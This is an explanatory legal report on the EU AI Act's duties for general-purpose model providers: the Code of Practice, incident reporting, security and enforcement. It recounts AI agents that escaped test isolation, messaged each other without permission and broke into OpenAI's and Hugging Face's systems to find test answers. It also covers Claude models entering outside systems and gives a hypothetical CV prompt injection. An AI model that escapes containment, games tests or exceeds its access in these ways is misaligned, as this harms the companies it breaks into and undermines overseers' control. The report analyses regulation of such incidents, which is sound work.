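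Fixed limits would be easier to enforce, but they could soon be out of date. Even the researchers who campaigned for rules on general-purpose AI in 2023 warned against writing narrow benchmarks into the law. The AI Office could instead make enforcement easier by publishing examples of risk tiers it considers too lenient.

The companies also influenced the standard that now applies to them. Anthropic says the frameworks in the Code build on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy for managing its models' risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that lawmakers use such policies as a source and point of reference. The paper assesses twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management, including practices in nuclear power, aviation and finance. This is more demanding than comparing AI companies with each other, because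 the industry's "state of the art" may itself lag behind established practice.

### What companies do in practice

The full model reports go only to the AI Office, so outsiders must rely on what companies publish. Anthropic now has two policies. It uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out its tiers for evaluating models and its approach to safeguards and incidents, to comply with California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what Anthropic considers best practice, even where that differs from the law. This separation lets Anthropic promise more than the law requires, but regulators can't necessarily enforce promises in the voluntary policy.

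OpenAI says its own frameworks guide decisions on risk assessment, safeguards, model reporting and outside expert advice, which are also the Code's main subjects. The company works with US and UK government institutes on external testing. For companies without a framework, METR (2025) has published a sample framework that marks which passages come from the Code or the Act.

The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is an outside assessment of such work. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, graded nine developers from A to F.

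| Developer | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D- | D |
| Z.ai | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The institute used its own criteria, so an F isn't evidence that a company breached Article 55. Some developers may also do more than they disclose. Still, no company scored above C+ for risk assessment, and only Anthropic scored above C+ for its written framework. The institute also found that even the industry's leaders were retreating from earlier safety commitments.

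A company can weaken a voluntary policy whenever it likes, but a signatory to the Code that weakens its framework must give the AI Office its reasons and show that the risks remain acceptable. The European Commission promised that, until its enforcement powers began in August 2026, it would not treat signatories as having broken the Code if they hadn't yet implemented every commitment.

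## Reporting serious incidents and securing the model

Even a careful risk assessment can miss something, and safeguards can fail. Article 55(1)(c) therefore requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and to report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 55(1)(d) requires providers to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

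In July 2025, around the time the EU's reporting duty began to apply, only the EU and China required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Some US states have since passed their own reporting laws.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it results, directly or indirectly, in:

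- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which industry has widely criticised. For example, harm to property must be "serious", but a breach of fundamental rights apparently does not have to be. If company B's recruitment tool unlawfully rejected one woman because of a bias in company A's model, that would count as a serious incident under a literal reading.

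Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains the separate reporting duty for high-risk systems but expressly excludes Article 55(1)(c). The Code of Practice doesn't settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents either, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

### Deadlines and contents of a report

The Code is more specific about timing. The European Commission's text sets a deadline for the first report according to the type of harm:

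| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within | Listed in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model | 5 days | No |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | Yes |

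The reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the incident. Reasonable suspicion counts as awareness, so the provider can't wait for proof. Suppose criminals use provider A's model to attack a hospital, permanently disrupting its operations, and a patient dies. If the police show A evidence of the model's role on 3 March, A must report by 5 March because of the disruption. If the death were the only harm, A would have until 13 March.

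The deadlines of two, ten and 15 days match those in Article 73 for high-risk systems. The Code adds the five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention. Under the Code, the Act's definitions take precedence over its own, so a provider could argue that the law requires it to report a breach only if the breach also caused one of the listed harms. A signatory has still promised to report a serious breach within five days.

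In its first report, A must state, as far as it knows:

- when the incident began and ended
- what harm it caused, and to whom
- the chain of events that led to it
- which model was involved, and what material shows its role
- what A has done or plans to do, and what it recommends that the authorities do

Until the incident is resolved, A must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. It adds an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, and any related patterns A has noticed, such as earlier near misses, which could have become serious incidents but didn't. A must keep its records for at least five years. The Commission published a standard reporting form in November 2025, according to Bénin Web TV's *l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*.

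A can report only the incidents it knows about, so signatories must follow police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and downstream providers how to report problems. B might notice a failure in its recruitment tool long before A does. From December 2027, B will also have to report serious incidents involving the tool to national authorities.

Under the Code, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the EU's data protection law, under which reporting a data breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. If companies expected an investigation after every report, they would have a reason to interpret "serious" narrowly.

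### Protecting the model from theft

A thief with a copy of A's model could remove its safeguards, as could someone who downloads a published model. The main things to protect are therefore the model's parameters (also called weights) and the computers and data centres that store or run them.

Under the European Commission's Code, A must specify which attackers its security should withstand. These must include at least non-state outside groups, each of which the Code describes as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Such a group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to A's systems. A must also guard against insiders, including disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models that try to copy themselves elsewhere.

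This minimum doesn't include foreign intelligence services, but A must add any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. A company with one of the world's most capable models would find it hard to justify assuming that no government will try to steal it.

The Code lists security objectives and measures for achieving them. A provider may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if it explains the choice in its report to the AI Office.

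| Objective | Examples of measures |
|---|---|
| Keep attackers out of the network | Multi-factor authentication, email filters, regular software updates |
| Control every copy of the parameters | A register of all devices that hold them, encryption, alerts if someone copies them to another device |
| Limit access to the model while it runs | Access only for people and software that need it, limits on how fast data can leave |
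| Guard against insiders | Background checks, isolated environments for models, checks for tampering with training data |
| Check that the protection works | Simulated attacks, rewards for reporting flaws, a security team that responds to alerts |

Limiting outgoing data can work because the model's files are so large. If each parameter takes up two bytes, A's 405-billion-parameter model fills 810 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in less than a day at 10 megabytes per second, but would need more than nine days at 1 megabyte per second, which would give A's security team much longer to notice.

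These commitments end when A publishes the parameters or securely deletes them. They also don't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. But this second exemption also covers the commitment to isolate models, and a model that escapes from a test can damage other companies' computers even if better models are freely available. A would then have to rely on its separate commitment to reduce systemic risks.

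### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face is an American platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities and had tried to isolate them from the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents running on the models got around the isolation, exchanged messages without permission, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. They were looking for answers to the test. At Hugging Face, they obtained some private data and credentials for internal systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

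The agents ran on two models. Agents running on a research model for internal use carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) said that it had never intended to release this model and had deactivated it after the incident. Agents running on the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated part of the attack and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
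| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage in its own systems |
| 10 to 12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

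### When OpenAI's report was due

OpenAI had signed the Code, so it had five days to submit a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. It knew of its models' involvement on 20 July, so the report was due by 25 July. If Hugging Face had counted as critical infrastructure and the disruption had been irreversible, the deadline would have been 22 July.

OpenAI seems to have met either deadline. On 23 July, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent a notification, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. An official quoted in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said the Commission had heard of the incident before the public did. The Commission hasn't published the notification, so outsiders can't check whether it contained everything the Code requires.

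The warning signs in May and early July are harder to judge. They came before the attack on Hugging Face, so they couldn't have triggered the reporting deadline for that incident. But they show how much reporting depends on communication inside a company. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how extensively the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen some of this activity in May. The Code's deadline runs from when the "Signatories become aware", but the Code doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. If only senior managers' knowledge counted, a company whose teams didn't share information would have more time to report.

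The agents' earlier behaviour may have been a near miss. The Code requires providers to include related near misses in the final report on a serious incident, and a near miss can also require them to reassess a model's risks. The Code doesn't require a separate incident report for a near miss.

### Whether an incident during testing counts

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Experts doubted that it did, according to Hardwareluxx's summary of the report. A Commission official replied that the Act could apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that lawyers contested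 the Act's reach.

OpenAI has a stronger case for exempting the research model than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it never planned to put the research model on the market. Sol was already a commercial model, so testing it in July wasn't testing "before" release. Since agents running on Sol took part in the attack, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the whole incident fell outside the Act.

The two models might count as one under the Commission's guidelines if OpenAI built both from the same pre-training run. OpenAI's duties for Sol would then extend to the research model. OpenAI describes the two as comparable in scale, but that doesn't show whether they share a pre-training run.

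Article 55(1)(b) also supports the Commission's position, since it covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development. The Commission's Code applies the reporting commitment to the "entire model lifecycle". But neither text removes the research exemption, and the Code can't extend the Act. The Commission's argument is therefore strongest if the escape ended the exemption. Once agents attack another company's working systems, the activity is no longer confined to a laboratory.

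Even then, the incident must have caused one of the harms in Article 3(49). The theft of credentials and the damage to Hugging Face's systems might count as serious harm to property. If the private data included personal information about people in the EU, the attack might also have involved a breach of data protection law. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report this incident, but that the duty may not cover future ones.

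### Which other duties the incident involved

The agents' access to OpenAI's own infrastructure raises questions about whether OpenAI met the security requirement in Article 55(1)(d). The agents gained administrator rights on a research cluster, a group of computers that supported OpenAI's test environments. The Code treats a model that abuses its access in this way as an insider threat, and requires isolated environments to reduce the risk that it copies itself elsewhere. OpenAI had such environments, but they failed. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the Act, because the Act requires "adequate" security and the agents used flaws nobody had known about. The AI Office would have to judge whether OpenAI should have responded more strongly to the warnings in May and early July.

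The security duty protects a provider's model from attackers but does much less to stop that model from harming other companies. The attack on Hugging Face fits better under the duty to assess and limit systemic risks, which include cyber offence and loss of control. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents at the end of July, after reviewing more than 140,000 test runs and finding that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. A configuration error at Irregular, a company that helped with the tests, had given the models internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The models got in through weak passwords and poorly protected services. Anthropic informed the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly.

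### Incidents that others discovered

In two other cases, independent researchers made an incident public before OpenAI did. The first involved DseWiki, a German website for programmers. Between 11 May and 2 July, the site was used as a message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, some of which tried to exploit its security flaws. The researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*.

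It isn't clear whether OpenAI reported the DseWiki case. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, asked about the case, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but wouldn't say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI hadn't reported the case. Regnier may have been referring to the Hugging Face report. If OpenAI did file a report for DseWiki, the law may not have required it, as *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argued.

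The second case involved RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI hadn't filed a formal report. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. If OpenAI's account is correct, there was probably no serious incident to report. Euractiv concluded that OpenAI might be interpreting the duty fairly narrowly.

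### The Commission's questions in November

The AI Office sent its first information requests in August. About ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data, as TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported. dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, had confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

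On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about the incidents. It asked how many there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reported on the questions after Virkkunen spoke to journalists in Lisbon. She said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

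Her remarks point to a weakness in the reporting duty, though they don't prove that either company broke the law. A provider has no duty to report an incident that isn't serious, and can't report one it hasn't discovered. The AI Office receives separate reports on the incidents that each company has noticed and judged serious, but it also needs information on the others to know how often agents escape. If agents left the test environment in 40 of a provider's 100,000 tests without causing harm, the provider might not have to file a single incident report, even though those escapes could be the best warning of a serious incident to come.

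The Commission could address part of this problem by explaining when an escape counts as serious and by asking providers for regular figures on near misses. Better definitions wouldn't help with incidents that companies fail to detect. For those, the AI Office depends on the companies' own monitoring and on outsiders, such as the researchers who found the activity on DseWiki.

Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

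## The Code of Practice and other ways to show compliance

Articles 53 and 55 state what a provider must achieve but leave much of the method open, so the provider also has to convince the Commission that its measures are sufficient. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), it can do this by following a code of practice, complying with a European harmonised standard, or demonstrating "alternative adequate means of compliance".

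| Way to show compliance | Available now? | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Yes, since August 2025 | Evidence of compliance, which the Commission weighs case by case |
| Harmonised standard | No, none exists for general-purpose models | Presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers |
| Other adequate means | Yes | No special effect; the provider must explain and justify its own measures |

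Until a standard exists, a company has to choose between the Code and a method of its own.

### What signing achieves

A company that signs the whole Code can use its adherence as evidence that it meets most of Article 53 and all of Article 55. When the Code came out, the European Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways would have. According to the Commission's guidelines, the AI Office will mainly check whether a signatory keeps its commitments, and may take those commitments into account when setting a fine. Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

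The Code doesn't cover every duty in Chapter V. A provider that signs it must still publish its training summary on the AI Office's separate template, notify the Commission of models with systemic risk and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative.

Signing the Code also doesn't show that A keeps its promises. If A skips the outside tests that the Code requires for its 405-billion-parameter model, it can no longer point to the Code as evidence that it evaluated the model properly. But the AI Office can't fine A merely for breaking a voluntary commitment. It would have to find that A had breached Article 55.

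In November 2026, three think tanks and campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called for full enforcement of both the Act and the Code in an open letter (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Strictly speaking, the Commission can enforce only the Act. The letter's stronger point is that the EU needs to be able to verify claims about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves.

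### Why the Code gives no presumption of conformity

EU lawmakers state in recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". According to the European Commission, only harmonised standards give this presumption, which puts the burden of proof on the authorities. Many summaries overstate the Code's legal effect. The law firm UGGC Avocats, for example, wrote that adherence should give providers a "presumption of compliance".

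Suppose the AI Office doubts that A tested its model's hacking abilities rigorously enough. If A had followed a harmonised standard on model evaluation, the AI Office would have to presume that A had complied unless the Office could show otherwise. If A had followed the Code instead, that would be evidence in A's favour, but the AI Office could still conclude that Article 55 required more.

The difference matters most where the Code requires less than the Act. For instance, completing the Code's documentation form isn't enough to comply with Article 53, because the form leaves out evaluation results that the article requires.

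A member of the European Parliament raised a similar problem with energy use. The Act requires up-to-date information on a model's energy consumption, but the Code appears to exempt providers from this requirement in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could decide only whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The European Ombudsman announced an inquiry into this reply and asked for a first meeting by 20 March 2026 (*Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). If the Commission is right, it can endorse a code despite a known gap, and a provider that relies on the gap does so at its own risk.

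### What changed in Article 56(6)

The original Act was unclear about how a code acquired legal effect. Articles 53 and 55 mention an "approved" code, but Article 56(6) contained two procedures. In the first, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed whether a code was adequate. In the second, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision on which member states vote, and give it "general validity within the Union" (old wording, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu).

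The Commission's statements differed on what gives the Code legal effect. Its FAQ pointed to an implementing act, while its guidelines, published eight days after the Code, relied on the adequacy assessment. The Commission and the Board found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply.

The Omnibus settled the question by removing the implementing act:

| | Original Article 56(6) | Since 27 July 2026 |
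|---|---|---|
| Who assesses whether a code is adequate | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
| Who publishes the assessment | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission |
| Approval with general validity | Possible through an implementing act | No longer possible |

In recital 41, the European Union explains that codes have too little legal effect to need formal approval, and that providers should be able to rely on a code assessed as adequate. The drafting is untidy, because Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still contain the word "approved", and the recital cites Article 54(2), which concerns representatives, evidently in place of Article 55(2). But the intention is clear, and the Code has passed the adequacy assessment, which is the only one still required.

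The change also removed a way to extend the Code to companies that hadn't signed it. The meaning of "general validity" was unclear, but on one reading it would have made the Code the only acceptable way for any provider to show compliance. The member of Parliament who complained about energy reporting had asked for this kind of approval so that the Code would apply uniformly across the EU.

The Commission keeps a related power under the current Article 56. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may replace it with binding "common rules" for Articles 53 and 55. It can't make an adequate code binding.

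### How the Code was written

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The AI Office chose them, and they worked unpaid. Most had a background in computer science or AI governance, while those responsible for copyright were lawyers. More than half worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford and universities in Montreal and Ottawa.

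One of the Code's four working groups covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should manage it internally. The AI Office received 427 responses to its opening consultation, and participants could comment on each draft.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Nearly 1,000 people attend the opening meeting |
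| 14 November 2024 | First draft, 36 pages |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, 66 pages |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, in four documents |
| 2 May 2025 | The Act's deadline passes without a final text |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code, in three chapters |

The Code's chairs didn't need consensus, as European standards bodies do. They could adopt rules that most participants opposed, and sometimes did. However, the Code would have had little effect unless companies signed it and the Commission and the Board accepted it, so the chairs couldn't ignore any of them.

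### Extreme harms or fundamental rights

The main dispute over the safety rules was which risks every provider of a highly capable model should have to examine. One side wanted to concentrate on extreme harms, such as weapons and loss of control, while the other wanted to give equal weight to fundamental rights, including protection from discrimination.

The second draft of the Code required providers to assess a list of systemic risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination, and let them choose whether to consider additional risks. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that discrimination become optional, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory with the German group LobbyControl. The third draft made that change, requiring providers to examine discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee the risk and it was specific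 to the model's most advanced capabilities.

The companies had a legal argument that discrimination is not a systemic risk, since Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most capable models, and much older models also discriminate.

Civil society groups objected that the change would shift responsibility to companies like B, which didn't train the model. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, pointed out that providers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

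Hacker and colleagues question the Act's idea of systemic risk. In finance, where the term comes from, a risk is systemic because a failure spreads from one institution to others, as in 2008, regardless of how advanced any one institution is. By analogy, if employers, banks and online platforms all use the same model, one bias can distort hiring, lending and content moderation at once, even if older models have the same bias. This is a good reason to change the Act's definition, but a weaker criticism of the Code, because the chairs had to use the definition lawmakers gave them.

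The final Code kept the two levels but strengthened the lower one. Every signatory must search for risks beyond the four named ones, including risks to fundamental rights. After that search, a signatory can still conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk of its model.

The Commission has since given fundamental rights more prominence. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four named risks as dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The statement doesn't change the Code, but a provider that ignored discrimination should expect the AI Office to ask for an explanation.

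### How much influence the companies had

Companies that develop models had better access to the chairs than other participants. The AI Office invited them to separate workshops, and 15 American companies made up nearly half of the reported guest list, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. About 350 other organisations took part mainly through large online meetings, where they couldn't unmute themselves. They had to submit questions in advance and vote for the ones they wanted answered. Civil society groups didn't get their own workshop until after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

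Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, but that is weak evidence of how much time each participant had with the people writing the text.

According to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. In April, Euronews (2025) reported that the US government's mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

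The chairs have said little in public about these criticisms, and confidentiality agreements bar them from disclosing details of the drafting without permission until July 2030. With the third draft, they published explanatory material for outsiders and invited written comments until 30 March 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. One of the copyright chairs later defended the provider workshops, arguing that Article 56 gives providers a special role, that only they have to meet the duties, and that they know the technology best. He added that the chairs could also meet any other participant who asked.

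These are good reasons to consult the companies, but they don't explain why civil society groups had to wait until the third draft for a workshop, or settle whether lobbying changed the text. On discrimination, the companies got what they had asked for, but the Act's definition may have persuaded the chairs. The evidence of influence is stronger on copyright. The third draft reduced the commitment to investigate datasets obtained from others to reasonable efforts, and the final Code dropped it.

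The companies' main leverage was that they could refuse to sign, since a code without the leading developers' signatures would have achieved little. The Commission also had some leverage, because it could have imposed common rules if the process had failed. The result was a compromise that kept outside testing in the final text despite industry opposition.

Critics also questioned the independence of the consultants helping the AI Office run the process. Euronews (2025) reported in June that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl planned to complain to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest. Among the consultants, Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award; Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model developers; and the think tank CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. The consultants organised meetings and summarised comments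 but didn't write the Code. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic.

### Who has signed and who has refused

The European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code in September 2026.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI, along with Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta |
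| Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |
| Not signed | Meta and major Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek |

The first list, in August 2025, had 26 companies, according to Kroet (2025), so some have since dropped off. A separate code on labelling AI-generated content has more than 180 signatories, but it concerns Article 50, not Chapter V.

xAI's choice is unusual. Article 56(7) lets providers without systemic-risk models sign only the parts on Article 53. xAI did the opposite: it signed the chapter for the most capable models and left out transparency and copyright. The Commission accepted this but requires xAI to show in other ways that it meets its documentation and copyright duties. xAI therefore hasn't promised to follow the Code's rules on opt-outs, although it still needs a policy for respecting them.

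Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. It had already called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to innovation in Europe, and had argued publicly that the Code went beyond the Act. A year later, Meta still had not signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

Meta is partly right that the Code goes beyond the Act. For example, the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches that fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, and it calls for outside evaluators, which Article 55 doesn't expressly require. But a voluntary code may ask for more than the law, and a company that objects to the extra commitments can decline to sign, as Meta did, while remaining bound by the Act.

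The same applies to Chinese developers that offer their models in the EU. The open-source exemption may spare some of them the documentation duties, but a company whose model carries systemic risk has to meet the same duties as OpenAI or Google, and has to show compliance without relying on the Code.

### What a company must do if it doesn't sign

A company that does not adhere to the Code must show the Commission that its own measures are adequate. In its guidelines, the Commission expects such companies to report those measures to the AI Office and suggests that they compare them with the Code's. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

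If a competitor of A had a model with systemic risk and hadn't signed the Code, it could replace the Code's risk tiers with another way of deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. It would have to explain what it tested, why its limits are appropriate and how its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. If it used no outside evaluators, it might argue that an internal team was independent enough and had better access to the model. The AI Office could reject that argument because the company's testing fell short of Article 55, but not just because the company had skipped a measure in the Code.

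The Code affects even companies that reject it, because an official judging an unfamiliar method will naturally compare it with the Code, which the Commission has already found adequate. This partly supports Meta's concern that all providers could come to be expected to make commitments beyond the Act. The choice of whether to sign matters less for small providers whose models do not pose systemic risk, because the Code's documentation form is fairly short and designing an alternative may take more work than completing it.

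### Progress on harmonised standards

The Act treats codes as a temporary solution until a harmonised standard is published. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover ten areas, including risk management, data quality and cybersecurity, but all ten concern high-risk systems rather than the duties for general-purpose models.

Even the standards for high-risk systems are late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to finish them by the end of 2026, including a small expert group to complete six of the most delayed drafts. On 12 July 2026, they adopted EN 18286, a standard for quality management, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The standard can create a presumption of conformity only after the Commission checks it against the Act and publishes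 a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

International standards don't fill the gap. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, helps organisations manage their use of AI, but the Commission says the standard's aims differ from those of the Act's rules on quality management. A provider could include an ISO certificate in its evidence, but it wouldn't shift the burden of proof.

A future standard for general-purpose models could also renew the dispute over industry influence. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry involvement in standard-setting could weaken the limits on AI agents. A weak standard would do more damage than a weak code, because complying with it would give providers a presumption of conformity. The risk isn't imminent, since work on a standard for Chapter V hasn't begun, and CEN and CENELEC took five years to adopt EN 18286 after setting up their joint AI committee in June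 2021.

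## How the AI Office investigates and punishes breaches

Under Articles 88 to 94 of the Act, the Commission, working through its AI Office, checks providers' claims of compliance, whichever way they choose to show it. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine providers. It has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

| Stage | Article | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | 89 and 90 | The AI Office notices a possible breach, or someone reports one |
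| Information | 91 | The Commission asks the provider for documents and answers |
| Evaluation | 92 | The AI Office or independent experts test the model |
| Measures | 93 | The Commission tells the provider to comply, reduce a risk or take the model off the market |
| Fine | 101 | The Commission penalises the provider after hearing its side |

The Commission can skip stages. If a provider ignores a request for information, for example, the Commission can fine it without testing the model.

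### Why the Commission enforces Chapter V alone

The Commission has "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce Chapter V (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). National authorities still supervise most AI systems, so *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes the Act's overall approach as hybrid.

The European Commission's *Recital 162* justifies central enforcement as a way to pool expertise. Company A's model is the same across the EU, and few people know how to test it. If each member state enforced the rules, 27 authorities would have to compete for those people, and Company A might have to give each one access to its model in turn. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that the EU's data protection law shows the problems with dividing enforcement among countries. National authorities enforce that law, and critics say some have too few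 staff and apply it inconsistently.

If the AI Office is slow, no other authority can take over. A national authority can ask the Commission to act but can't open its own case under Chapter V. The Commission also conducts the EU's trade policy, so a case against an American developer can become part of a wider dispute with the US government.

### What can start an investigation

The AI Office monitors providers itself, including whether signatories follow the Code, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89* sets out. It also relies on reports from others.

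| Who reports | Route | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A company that builds on the model | Complaint under Article 89(2) | It must identify itself and give reasons |
| A national authority | Request under Article 88(2) | It must need the Commission's help for its own work |
| The scientific panel | Qualified alert under Article 90 | A majority of its members must agree |
| An employee or contractor of the provider | Whistleblower Tool | The person must have a professional link to the provider |

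Suppose company B builds its recruitment tool on company A's new 405-billion-parameter model. An applicant hides instructions in a CV, and the model starts looking for security flaws in B's network, although A's filter should prevent this. B suspects that A tested the filter badly and complains to the Commission.

According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a downstream provider can complain about any breach of Articles 53 to 55. It must explain why it counts as a downstream provider and give enough detail for the Commission to assess the case. The Commission promises confidentiality, but the complainant depends on the model provider and may not want to risk the relationship. If the Commission later opens proceedings, the model provider's outside lawyers can normally see the documents the complainant sent. The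 model provider itself can see any that the Commission cites against it, with business secrets removed. The complainant can comment before the Commission closes a case that began with its complaint.

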